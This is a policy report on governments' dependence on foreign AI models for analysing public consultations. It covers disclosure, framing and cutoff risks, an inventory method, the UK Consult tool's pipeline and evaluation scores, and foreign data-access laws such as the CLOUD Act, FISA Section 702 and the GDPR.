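# State dependence on foreign AI models in public consultation and policy deliberation

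## What it means for a state to deliberate through a foreign model

Governments now use large language models, the kind of artificial intelligence behind chatbots, to help them gather views, weigh options and reach policy decisions. This deliberation includes public consultations, citizens' assemblies, parliamentary debate and officials' written advice to ministers. Models sort consultation responses, summarise debates and draft policy analysis. Most of the strongest models belong to companies in the United States or China, so almost any other state that wants one has to get it from abroad, on terms that a foreign company sets and a foreign government can alter.

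Suppose a care worker in a rural district fills in a web form for a national consultation on bus funding. She supports the proposed cap on fares, but adds that it does little for her because the last bus leaves before her shift ends. Her answer goes into a government tool that collects the responses. Britain's Consult is a tool of this kind, and Canada used language models to read the replies to its consultation on a national AI strategy. The tool sends her answer, with several thousand others, to a cloud company's data centre, where a foreign firm's model follows a written instruction to find the main themes and estimate how many people raised each. The minister receives a page of findings, with a line such as "most respondents backed the fare cap; some raised concerns about evening services". Her argument that a cheap fare is no use without a bus has become a concern about evening services.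 The minister cannot tell from the page whether this is a fair reading of what people wrote.

### What a model consists of, and who holds it

A language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights. The developer sets them in two stages. In pre-training, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text. In post-training, the developer uses sample answers and ratings of the model's output to shape how it answers. Post-training largely determines what the model refuses, how it handles contested subjects and which points it mentions. Inference means running the finished model on an input to get an output. The care worker's answer is used only for inference, so it doesn't change the weights.

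The provider is the company that develops the model and sets the terms for using it. The host is the organisation whose computers run the model, and it is often a different company. Anthropic and OpenAI get almost all of their computing power from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Two foreign firms may therefore handle a consultation response, each under its own terms.

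The provider of a closed model shares the weights only with hosts it chooses, and customers send text in and get text back. If the provider publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight, and anyone with suitable hardware can run it, including a ministry. *Buy versus Build an LLM*, a decision framework for governments (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), points out that most of these models, which people often call "open-source", are open only in their weights, so parts of the training data and process remain hidden. A ministry that downloads one can keep and alter it, but also inherits whatever judgements the developer trained into it, unless the ministry trains it further.

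The same framework ranks the ways of acquiring a model by how much control each gives. A government has the least control when it pays for each use through an interface that the provider manages. This requires almost no hardware, but the data leaves the government's network and the provider is responsible for security and availability. A dedicated copy takes more work to set up, but it can run in a government-approved cloud and its version does not change unexpectedly. Adapting an open-weight model gives more control again, and training one from scratch gives the most, though few states can afford it. Lu and colleagues expect most governments to combine these options, using commercial models for routine tasks and keeping tighter control where the stakes are high.

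### Three separate exposures

The care worker's answer faces three risks. The first is disclosure to someone other than the consulting government, whether the host, the provider or a foreign authority with legal power over either. Consultation responses can contain names, medical histories and complaints about employers, so disclosure matters to the people who write them as well as to the state. The second is framing, where the model changes what officials see. It may drop an argument, merge two that differ, or put one side's case in stronger words. The third is an access cutoff, where users lose the model, which can happen because of a state order, a provider's decision, sanctions, the model's retirement or business failure.

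"Dependence" is too broad a category to base decisions on, because a measure that addresses one risk, whether disclosure, cutoff or framing, can leave another unchanged. A ministry that runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines has removed most of the risk of disclosure and cutoff but none of the risk of framing. A ministry that uses a closed American model under a contract that forbids the provider to keep any data has reduced the risk of disclosure but can still be cut off.

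### Power at the hub of a network

Two of the exposures fit a theory that predates the current models. In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) ask how states coerce others through networks that businesses built for profit. They argue that newcomers to a network tend to connect to points that already have many connections, because a service is more useful when others use it and because a central firm learns faster than its rivals. A few hubs therefore come to carry most of the traffic, and their users find it hard to leave because each would have to persuade the others to leave too. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect the information that flows through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can watch all the rest. The state can also limit or penalise others' use of the hub,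 which they call the chokepoint effect.

Their main case is SWIFT, which banks use to send each other payment instructions. In 1977 about 500 firms in 22 countries used it; by 2016 some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries did. For much of the 1990s SWIFT refused authorities' requests for its records. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury compelled it by subpoena to hand over data, and SWIFT could not easily resist because it kept a mirror copy of its records in Virginia. In 2012 the European Union, prompted by American pressure and its own concerns about Iran's nuclear programme, barred SWIFT from serving listed Iranian banks. The banks lost their connection to the international payment system, and getting it back became one of Iran's chief demands in the nuclear talks.

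Farrell and Newman argue that to have this power, a state needs jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that allow it to use the hub, so location alone is not enough. In 2019, they judged that the United States could use the internet to watch other countries but lacked the legal means to make its companies cut them off. Export-control law has since supplied those means for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts how an American licensing order in June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, connected the episode with "overreliance on certain models", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

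Disclosure is thus the panopticon effect applied to consultation data, and an access cutoff is the chokepoint effect, at least when a state causes it. These concepts fit AI models imperfectly, because Farrell and Newman exempt markets that have many suppliers and need no shared infrastructure, and AI models fall somewhere between such a market and SWIFT. A bank benefits when other banks join the payment network, but a ministry's summaries don't improve when another ministry uses the same model, and it can change models without others having to do the same. Scale and cost do more to create hubs in AI than network effects do, and their effect is strongest among the cloud hosts, which Farrell and Newman already counted as hubs in 2019.

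A state that uses a hub against others also harms its own interests. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, contrasts the June order with Washington's campaign to export American AI, at a time when other countries' ambitions for independence are growing. The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whose work Farrell and Newman dispute, had long argued that dependence tends to be mutual. *The Weaponized World Economy*, a later essay by Farrell, also describes a world in which other powers have chokepoints of their own. The theory is good evidence that a hub state can monitor or cut off a consultation tool, but much weaker evidence of how often a state will do so.

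The theory does not cover framing. SWIFT delivers a payment instruction as the bank wrote it, and whoever controls the hub can read the message or stop it. A model produces a new text from the one it receives, so it can change how the content is framed. This can affect a minister's briefing without an order from any government, because the provider's ordinary post-training is enough, and the provider may not know about the effect. The usual remedies for surveillance and cutoff, such as local hosting, do not show whether a summary is faithful, so someone has to compare it with the submissions.

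### How concentrated the supply is

The most often quoted estimate is that the United States and China have ninety per cent of the computing power needed to develop and deploy frontier AI. It comes from *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. CNAS also reports that companies in those two countries have developed virtually all of the top-ranked models. Woodward and Rogoyski cite CNAS for the same ninety per cent figure. CNAS relies on Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, which estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance (the combined power of large groups of AI chips) and China had 15 per cent.

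The number comes from a single dataset, which covered an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the capacity that existed in March 2025. Epoch AI thought the overall distribution broadly representative, but has since retired the dataset. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used customs records and data on domestic chip production to estimate that 72 per cent of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Their combined share is roughly 82 per cent, which leaves the rest of the world nearly a fifth instead of a tenth.

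Both estimates count chips by location, so an American company's data centre in Frankfurt counts as German. As *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes, a machine's location does not determine who owns it or who may use it. Counting by owner shifts the balance sharply. According to Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent, excluding smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. Ownership is probably the more useful measure for a government worried about foreign legal orders.

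These figures concern who can develop the strongest models and serve them to millions of people. They don't show that a state needs a foreign company to summarise a consultation. Sorting ten thousand comments takes a tiny fraction of that capacity, and smaller models can perform well. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters (individual weights) than xAI's Grok 4 and gets comparable results on several benchmarks. Those results don't establish whether a smaller model reads citizens' comments well enough, but a ministry can test that.

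### Why a consultation summary is not ordinary office software

A consultation summary makes claims about the public, for example that most respondents backed the fare cap, and these are harder to check than a spreadsheet's sum or a sentence an official typed into a word processor. Checking such a claim requires access to the submissions, time to read them and some reason for doubt. The minister usually has none of these, and the care worker knows only her own answer. The officials could check, but they adopted the tool to avoid reading everything. Omissions are especially hard to catch because nothing in the summary shows that an argument is missing. Lu and colleagues observe that public bodies increasingly treat model outputs as trusted inputs to their decisions, which suggests that checking is not keeping pace with this reliance.

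A serious counterargument is that states have relied on foreign software for decades. In *Policymakers need sovereign AI, not commercial gadgets*, Ciriello, Thow and Chen (2026) argue that Australia should build public alternatives, but they also report that its government already has whole-of-government Microsoft contracts and makes widespread use of Amazon's cloud. If the care worker's answer is already stored on an American company's server, using an American model may add little to the risk of disclosure. Complete independence is also unattainable, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and CNAS concludes that no country, including the United States, can control everything that frontier systems need.

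Quality may be the stronger argument for using a foreign model. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, describe a choice between "meaningful deliberation for the few" and superficial participation for the many. Citizens' assemblies typically seat 50 to 200 people. Open comment periods let everyone contribute, but agencies struggle to find the useful points in large volumes of often duplicated text. Models can group, summarise and translate thousands of contributions, at a price that has fallen roughly tenfold a year for work of equal quality. A foreign model should therefore be compared with a tired team that has six weeks and a backlog, and that might sample one response in ten and never reach the care worker's. If the domestic substitute reads responses less well than the foreign model, the state gains independence, but the care worker's response is handled less well.

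Enríquez and colleagues acknowledge, however, that model-written summaries often underrepresent minority viewpoints, and they want models kept at a distance from formal decisions. Human summarisers also omit minority views, but their mistakes vary, while a single model used across a government can repeat the same mistake in every consultation. With a human summary, a minister can also ask the official responsible why a point was left out.

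The precedent of foreign software therefore applies well to disclosure, where such software has already created much of the risk. It applies less well to cutoff, because a model reached over the internet can stop working the day a foreign government changes its licensing rules, while a word processor installed on a ministry's own computers keeps running. It hardly applies to framing, since ministers did not rely on office software to interpret public opinion. A domestic model could misread the care worker just as badly, but a government can question a domestic developer under its own law and may have no such power over a company abroad.

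## Recording where foreign models enter a consultation

A government can weigh these risks only for the models it knows it is using. Those models can be hard to list, because a model may be part of a purpose-built tool, a contractor's service or the office software that officials already have. An inventory is a table with a row for each point where a model handles the public's responses or the advice based on them.

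### How to compile the inventory

Starting from the tasks is easier than starting from a list of software. Officials write down each task between the web form and the page the minister reads: collecting responses, translating them, sorting them into themes, summarising them and drafting advice. They then ask whoever does each task, including contractors, which programs handled the text.

In *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, Leam (2026) describes an analyst who pastes a consultation response into a chat window, and a script that runs an entire archive through a commercial model. A purchasing register would probably list the account used to pay for the script, but it could easily omit the analyst's use of the chat window. Leam also reports that two Cambridge researchers, Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle, tried four ways of analysing 63 United Nations texts with AI and found no technical criterion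 for choosing among them. Someone in the department therefore has to choose, and the inventory should name that person.

Each use of a model gets its own row, with seven entries:

- the provider;
- the host;
- the exact model version, because a provider can change or retire a version while the product keeps its name;
- the country where each company has its legal seat, because authorities there may be able to demand the data;
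- who holds the weights, because nobody else can keep the model running if the provider withdraws it;
- what data passes to the model, including any names and contact details;
- what the team would do without the model, and how long that would take.

The software's settings and cloud account records are better evidence of which model is in use than a product name, which rarely identifies it. Each row needs a date. If nobody knows an answer, officials should write "unknown", since a later reader may take a blank to mean that the question doesn't apply.

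### How Consult sorts responses

The UK government's Consult is a useful case because its developers have published its code, an account of each task and several evaluations. The Incubator for AI, a team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), built it to speed up the analysis of consultations. The government runs about 500 consultations a year, and analysing them takes officials around 75,000 days and costs £20 million, according to the UK government's *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*.

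DSIT's *Consult*, a public transparency record from May 2025, divides the work into six tasks. A language model carries out all of them, with a separate written instruction for each. The care worker's answer about bus fares would pass through them like this:

1. Question expansion. The model rewrites the consultation question so that it makes sense on its own, usually with context from a summary of the consultation's aims. "Do you agree with proposal 4?" might become a full sentence about capping bus fares.
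2. Sentiment analysis. The model labels each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal. The care worker supports the cap, so she would presumably count as agreeing.
3. Topic generation. The software batches responses by label, and the model lists the topics it finds in each batch. The care worker's complaint about the last bus now sits among the answers of other supporters.
4. Topic condensation. The model merges similar topics from different batches into a much shorter list. Her point about late shifts could disappear into "evening services" here.
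5. Topic refinement. The model rewords the topics so that they are neutral and easier to use.
6. Topic mapping. The model reads each response again and assigns it any number of topics from the final list, or none, and gives a reason.

Officials can then count how many people raised each topic. For example, the Independent Water Commission (2025), a review of the water industry in England and Wales that used Consult, reported that 19 per cent of the 361 people who gave "other" as their top priority for the water system mentioned nationalisation.

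The model receives the full text of each response three times, for labelling, topic generation and mapping. The department's account of its aims is added at the first task and can influence all the later ones. The software checks that each output has the right structure, but it would accept a wrong topic in that structure. Analysts write the consultation report themselves, so whatever they use to write it needs a separate row in the inventory.

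### How a form can miss the provider

In the transparency record, the team answered "No" under external supplier involvement and entered "N/A" for the supplier's name and role, the procurement procedure and the terms of access to data. Much further down, under the heading for models, the team listed GPT-4o, a model by the American company OpenAI, on Microsoft's Azure cloud service.

Both answers are defensible. Civil servants wrote Consult, so no outside firm supplied the tool. The model came through a cloud environment that the Cabinet Office already provided, so the project had no new purchase to report. But an auditor who searched such records by supplier would find neither OpenAI nor Microsoft. A better question for the form would be which organisations receive the text and which of them could stop the tool from working.

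The gap also appears in other documents. The Independent Water Commission told the public in its account of its methods that it had used a "Government" AI-assisted tool, and a footnote named DSIT as the owner. This was accurate, but respondents could not learn from it which company's model had processed their responses.

Filling in the inventory from DSIT's record gives the following row, turned on its side for legibility.

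| Entry | Sorting responses with Consult, May 2025 | Still to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | OpenAI | Whether another model has replaced GPT-4o |
| Host | Microsoft for the model; Amazon's London data centre for the application and databases | Where Microsoft runs the model |
| Model version | "2024-02-01" | The actual release of GPT-4o |
| Legal seat | United States for all three companies | Which subsidiaries signed the contracts |
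| Weights | OpenAI, and Microsoft as host | Any right to continued use |
| Data | Free-text answers | Whether anyone removes personal details first |
| Without the model | Officials sort by hand, often for months, or pay a contractor | Whether anyone has tested a second model |

DSIT labels the date in the version entry as an API version, which identifies the interface through which software calls the model. A reader could mistake it for the model's version, but the date falls three months before OpenAI released GPT-4o. DSIT states that Microsoft and OpenAI cannot see the consultation responses or train on them, which leaves open what a foreign court or agency could demand. According to the record, the historic consultations used for testing contain no personal data, but a live consultation may well contain some.

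### Which model Consult uses now

No later official statement appears to name Consult's model. The record's page lists no update since 14 May 2025, when it described Consult as being in early development with a limited number of test users. The published evaluations of Consult's work for the Scottish Government and the Department for Work and Pensions do not identify the model either.

The code only hints at which model the pipeline uses. Incubator for AI's *ThemeFinder*, the open-source package that contains the pipeline, uses GPT-4o in its example. A more recent copy of the package's page includes a setting whose name contains "4_1" and "Sweden", which suggests that the team has used GPT-4.1 in a Swedish data centre, perhaps only for automatic testing. An official filling in the inventory should enter "GPT-4o in May 2025, now unknown" and ask the team which model it uses now.

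It is easier to establish which consultations Consult has handled. Its first live consultation was for the Scottish Government, on non-surgical cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* also lists the Independent Water Commission and the Digital Inclusion Action Plan, which drew about 800 responses. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) tested Consult on a consultation about disability benefits, with a view to using it on the full set of responses. In September 2026, Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* described Consult as working on a small number of live consultations, with no room for new ones and a wider roll-out planned for 2027.

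The water case is a reason to record exactly which responses a model handled. The government says Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, after which experts spent 22 hours checking the results. The Commission received 50,114 responses, over 48,000 of them through four campaigns, but it describes a narrower role for Consult. It says policy experts individually read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and charities, and that it considered 4,146 responses from two of the campaigns separately because they did not follow its questionnaire.

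### What the evaluations measured

DSIT's record describes two early studies. For topic generation, the team made up respondents and answers whose themes it already knew, and found that Consult's list of themes was representative and robust to spelling and grammar errors. For labelling, two policy advisers who had worked on a past consultation each reviewed 200 responses to each of three questions. A senior adviser, acting as supervisor, gave the answer they felt was right for every response, and the team scored both the AI and the advisers against those answers.

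The AI matched the supervisor about 95 per cent of the time on whether a response was relevant, and about 85 per cent on whether it agreed with the proposal. DSIT considers both results comparable to the human labellers'. On themes, the AI matched the supervisor 62 per cent of the time, while the human labellers did so 70 to 73 per cent of the time. DSIT's conclusion that the AI did about as well as one of the two labellers is generous given those numbers. However, the labellers agreed with each other only 62 per cent of the time, so there was no firm right answer. Partial matches, such as one theme right out of two, also counted as misses.

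Consult took three minutes on a sample that took people six hours. The human labellers also made 29 procedural errors in 1,200 responses, such as skipping part of an answer, and Consult made none.

The later evaluations use the F1 score, which does give credit for partial matches. It combines precision, the share of the themes assigned by the model that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct themes that the model found:

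F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a reviewer gives the care worker's answer two themes, "affordable fares" and "evening services", and the model assigns only "affordable fares". Its precision is 1, because its one theme is correct, and its recall is 0.5, so the F1 score is 2 × 1 × 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.67. For another respondent, the reviewer chooses one theme and the model assigns that theme plus a wrong one. Precision is now 0.5 and recall is 1, so the score is again 0.67. If the model gets a third response exactly right, it scores 1, and the average of the three is 0.78. Losing the care worker's main point lowers the average as much as adding a stray theme to someone else's answer.

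#### The Scottish trial

The Scottish consultation drew over 2,000 responses and had six open questions. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, report an average F1 score of 0.76. Four Scottish Government experts first revised and approved the themes, which they found demanding. Six experts then divided the responses among themselves and checked every one. They left Consult's themes unchanged for 60 per cent of responses and took a median of 23 seconds per response. If those responses scored 1, the remaining 40 per cent must have averaged only about 0.4. (The sum is approximate, because responses without any themes drop out of the score.)

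The reviewers saw Consult's themes before choosing their own. A person who has to untick a box to disagree will probably disagree less often than one who starts from a blank list, so the score of 0.76 may overstate how well the tool performs. Makinson and colleagues offer a benchmark of 0.81, which two reviewers scored against each other in an earlier test.

When the reviewers made changes, they added themes 1,671 times and removed them 763 times, so Consult missed more themes than it wrongly assigned. The largest gap was in the use of "Other", the label for arguments that no theme on the list covered, which Consult applied 47 times and the reviewers 793 times. Some of that difference was human error, and the reviewers later felt that Consult's original list of themes, which they had shortened, covered most of these points. The gap still suggests a risk to minority views, because a model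 that sorts answers into an approved list is unlikely to report an argument the list leaves out.

Makinson and colleagues put more weight on the ranking of themes, which they call the main driver of policy recommendations. Most themes moved by less than one place on average between Consult's version and the reviewers'. On the question they chose as an illustration, they describe the top three themes as unchanged. The same three themes stayed at the top, but Consult put theme A first, with 318 responses to theme B's 277, while the reviewers put theme B first, with 329 to theme A's 250. A minister who asked for the public's main concern would have got a different answer from each version.

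#### Larger tests

The government reports that Consult's F1 scores on the water responses were 0.79 and 0.82 against two groups of reviewers, who scored 0.74 against each other. It also reports that Consult agreed with at least one group almost 83 per cent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55 per cent of the time. The second comparison is unfair because Consult needed to match only one of the two groups. The F1 scores are fairer evidence, and they also show closer agreement between Consult and each group than between the groups themselves.

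The biggest test is the Department for Work and Pensions', reported in the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025). It involved 125 reviewers and 87,738 responses to 17 questions. Consult's agreement with a single reviewer scored 0.816, while agreement between pairs of reviewers scored 0.710. Consult also did about equally well on responses from people with and without a disability (0.819 and 0.815), which matters because the consultation was about disability benefits.

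A weakness of the headline comparison is that its scores come from different phases and different responses. The pairs of reviewers worked in an initial phase, while the score for Consult comes from a later one, after experts had given more feedback on the themes. Clearer themes would probably have raised agreement among people as well. The scores for responses from an online campaign show how much the phase can matter. In the initial phase, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against the two sets of reviewers, slightly below the 0.48 they scored against each other. In the later phase, it scored 0.86. The Incubator for AI considers this an encouraging improvement but does not explain it.

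These results are decent evidence that Consult sorts responses about as consistently as busy officials do, but much weaker evidence about dependence. The labelling study, the Scottish trial and the DWP evaluation did not test another provider's model on the same responses or measure what happens when the version changes. The rise from 0.76 in Scotland to 0.816 at the DWP doesn't isolate the effect of a model change either, because the topic, the reviewers and Consult's design all differed, and the model may have too.

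Testing another model should take fairly little work. ThemeFinder already works with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and with open-weight models such as Llama and Mistral. The departments also hold tens of thousands of responses with themes that people have checked, so a team could run the same responses through a second model and compare the scores. The test would somewhat favour the current model, because reviewers produced those themes by correcting its output. Labelling a few hundred responses from scratch would make the test fairer.

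### Contractors and office assistants

Victoria University of Wellington's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a trial of three language models to summarise and analyse public consultations, run with New Zealand's ministries for business, education and primary industries. It does not name the models or give the results, so for now the trial is mainly a precedent for ministries testing several models together.

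In another New Zealand case, a contractor, PublicVoice, used AI to analyse submissions on the proposed Regulatory Standards Bill. The Ministry for Regulation (2025), whose bill it was, told a citizen who asked about the analysis that processing took place both inside and outside the country. The ministry had agreed to processing in New Zealand, the European Union or the United States. The AI tools handled submitters' personal information, partly to find duplicates and to tell individuals from organisations. The ministry had no standalone privacy assessment, but it had assurances that nobody would train models on the data, that the tools would retain none of it and that only three staff, all in New Zealand, would have access.

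In its answer, the ministry did not name the company that made the model. PublicVoice's contract barred it from disclosing the submissions to any third party, and anyone compiling an inventory would have to establish whether the model's provider and host count as third parties. The inventory would also show that the Department of Internal Affairs translated the submissions written in te reo Māori, a task done without a foreign model.

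Other tools are in use within the UK government. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool evaluation* covers a separate system for finding themes in responses. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) describes a pilot that helps planning officers review, group and summarise comments on local plans. If several such tools rely on one provider, a single cutoff would stop them all, and separate departmental records would not show the shared dependence.

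Foreign models are easier to overlook when officials use them to draft advice. The UK government built its own assistant, Redbox, which at its peak helped 5,330 officials summarise documents and draft briefing notes. It stopped developing Redbox after companies began to offer similar tools, such as Microsoft Copilot, often as part of existing software deals. An official can therefore start drafting advice with a foreign model without a new purchase.

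### Ranking the uses

Once the rows are complete, officials can rate each use for sensitivity and difficulty of replacement. Sensitivity is the harm that disclosure or a distorted account would do. Difficulty of replacement is the time and quality the team would lose if the model stopped working halfway through a consultation. The ratings below are a starting point for a large national consultation, with the most pressing use at the top.

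| Use | Sensitivity | Difficulty of replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting thousands of responses into themes | High: every response in full, and counts that guide ministers | High by hand; moderate with a second model already tested |
| Summarising long submissions | High: a reader cannot see what is missing | Moderate: experts can read them, as the Water Commission's did |
| Drafting advice to ministers | High: unpublished options, and the wording of the choice | Low: officials can write it themselves |
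| Translating responses | Medium: errors affect fewer people, but affect them badly | Moderate: depends on finding translators |
| Collecting responses | Medium: personal details, but little room for distortion | Low: an ordinary web form will do |

In a small consultation with 200 responses, two officials could sort the responses without the model in a few days, so sorting would rank much lower in the table.

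The ratings also change as a tool spreads. In May 2025 the UK government expected Consult to handle major consultations soon without officials reviewing every response. If that becomes routine after the 2027 roll-out, departments may let their contracts for manual analysis lapse, and fewer officials will have practice in sorting responses by hand. The last entry in Consult's row, which records what the team would do without the model, would then need updating even if the provider, host and model had stayed the same.

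## Finding out who can lawfully obtain citizens' submissions

The inventory row for Consult lists a data centre in London and three American companies. Courts and intelligence agencies address their demands to companies, so an American court can order a company to produce a file stored in London if its staff in Seattle can open it. An official therefore has to find out which companies can read the submissions, which governments have legal power over those companies, and what each government may ask for.

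### American warrants for data abroad

In 2016, an appeals court ruled that American law did not require Microsoft to hand over a customer's data stored in Ireland, even though investigators in a drugs case had a warrant for it. Congress reversed that result in March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court, by passing the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act. A sentence the act added to Title 18 of the U.S. Code requires providers of electronic communication or remote computing services to preserve or disclose customers' communications and records in their "possession, custody, or control", whether these are inside or outside the United States. A remote computing service offers storage or processing to the public. That definition clearly covers a cloud host, and probably also a company that runs a model on its customers' text.

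The answer then depends almost entirely on what "control" means, which the Act does not define, as *Defining the Scope of 'Possession, Custody, or Control' for Privacy Issues* (2019) points out. Suppose a German subsidiary runs a server in Frankfurt and only the subsidiary's staff have the passwords. Whether the American parent controls the data may depend on whether it can order those staff to log in, and a ministry can rarely see the internal rules that determine this.

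The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) defends the Act as a clarification that gave investigators no new powers. To get the content of communications, investigators must persuade an independent judge that there is probable cause to believe a specific crime has occurred and that the account contains evidence of it. The warrant must also describe the data they want. A warrant for every response to the bus consultation seems unlikely under that test, but a warrant for one bus company's submission in a price-fixing investigation is more plausible.

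According to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute, a provider has 14 days to ask the court to change or block an order if disclosure would conflict with the law of a foreign government that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia have such agreements. The provider must preserve the data while the court weighs both countries' interests. The provider decides whether to use this procedure, and the ministry may never learn that there was an order.

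The United States is one of many countries that claim this power. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which had more than 60 parties in 2019, requires each party to be able to compel companies on its territory to produce data they control, with no exception for data stored abroad. The Department of Justice lists Australia, Canada, France, Ireland and the United Kingdom among the countries that assert such authority. The department has an interest in making American law look ordinary, but the convention's wording supports its claim. A Danish ministry that moves its data from an American host to a French one therefore exposes the data to French orders instead of American ones. If the French company does enough business in the United States, American courts may claim jurisdiction over it as well.

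### Section 702 after its lapse

Unlike warrants, which serve criminal investigations, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets US agencies gather foreign intelligence without suspecting anyone of a crime. They can target people who are not American and whom they reasonably believe to be abroad. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) describes the procedure. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a certification that sets out how agencies will choose targets and handle what they collect. A special court reviews the certification and can approve it for up to a year. The government then directs communications companies to help, without a separate court order for each target.

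Congress let the section lapse on 12 June 2026, but collection continues because the law keeps existing authorisations in force until they expire. The court approved the latest certifications on 17 March 2026, which according to the Brennan Center, an American legal institute, preserves the authority until March 2027. Companies must either comply with the directives they have already received or challenge them before the special court. If they lose and still refuse, the court can hold them in contempt.

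Renewal is likely but not certain. The government attributes more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing to information from section 702, Michigan Public (2026) reported when the section lapsed. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, describes an attempt to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill before the arrival of a new Congress that would be more inclined to reform the section. Renewal was still undecided on 18 November. The main reform on offer would require agencies to get a warrant before searching the collected data for Americans' communications. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) infers from the proposals that agencies could still search foreigners' data without one.

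American agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets under section 702 in 2025, a tiny share of the people who use American services. Agencies identify targets by details such as email addresses and phone numbers. If a ministry strips out contact details and sends ten thousand consultation answers from one government account, an agency looking for one respondent's email address would not find it there. But the government account is itself a plausible target, because a foreign government's plans on trade or sanctions are ordinary foreign intelligence.

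That would remain true if Congress never renewed the section. The government would then generally need an individual order under another part of FISA, which requires probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The care worker would be much safer under this stricter rule. The department reading her answer would gain less, because FISA's definition of a foreign power includes foreign governments.

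### China's National Intelligence Law

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, which took effect in 2017, requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to request that help. Neither article requires a court to approve the request or exempts data held abroad.

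People disagree about how far these duties extend in practice. Article 8 requires the agencies to respect human rights, and the phrase "in accordance with the law" in Article 7 could limit what they may ask for. China's government maintains that it doesn't ask companies to break local law by handing over data stored abroad, but a foreign ministry has no good way to verify this. American intelligence orders are also secret, but American agencies publish yearly statistics, companies can contest directives before a court, and the government often releases redacted versions of the court's opinions after some months. These differences are real, but none gives a foreign respondent much protection.

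The law affects services that a Chinese company runs, including those in its overseas data centres. It affects an open-weight model on a ministry's own machines much less, but officials should still check that the surrounding software makes no outside connections. An engineer can do this by blocking the machine's internet access and seeing whether the tool still works.

### What European law prohibits

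Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the processing of personal data that reveals political opinions, religious beliefs, ethnic origin, trade union membership or health, unless an exception applies. Consultation responses often contain such data. The care worker's view of the fare cap is arguably a political opinion, and another respondent might mention a disability to explain why they need the bus. A ministry can rely on an exception, such as a law that serves a substantial public interest, but it must identify one before it sends the responses to a model.

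Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's judgment or an agency's order to disclose personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on mutual legal assistance. The regulation's other grounds for transferring data still apply, so a company may look for one of those instead. Article 48 cannot cancel an American court's order against an American company. The US Department of Justice acknowledges that conflicting laws can force a provider to choose which one to follow, and that it may face consequences for breaking the other. Article 48 therefore gives the provider an argument to make in court, and gives a European regulator grounds to punish it if it discloses data in breach of the regulation.

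The EU–US Data Privacy Framework, in effect since 2023, addresses only whether personal data may go to participating American companies without further safeguards. Over 3,700 organisations take part. The Court of Justice of the European Union had struck down two earlier arrangements, in 2015 and 2020, after complaints by the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems. According to eucrim's *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection*, the United States responded by limiting its intelligence agencies through an executive order and creating a Data Protection Review Court, to which Europeans can bring complaints.

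Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the framework, and lost on 3 September 2025. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) lists the four grounds of his appeal to the Court of Justice. He argues that the review court is not independent enough of the American government, and that it was not properly established by law. He also objects that American agencies can collect data in bulk, as it travels from Europe, without independent authorisation beforehand. The General Court thought it enough that judges could review the collection afterwards. His last objection is that the president can secretly update the list of purposes for which bulk collection is allowed.

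The appeal was still pending in November 2026. By then the framework had another problem, because the US Supreme Court had upheld President Trump's removal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that enforces companies' promises under the framework. The campaign group noyb responded with *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*. In July the European Data Protection Board asked the European Commission to review the framework, and by August Schrems was drafting a new challenge. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) quotes a Commission official who replied that the ruling mainly concerns the commercial side of the arrangement and leaves other legal tools for transfers intact.

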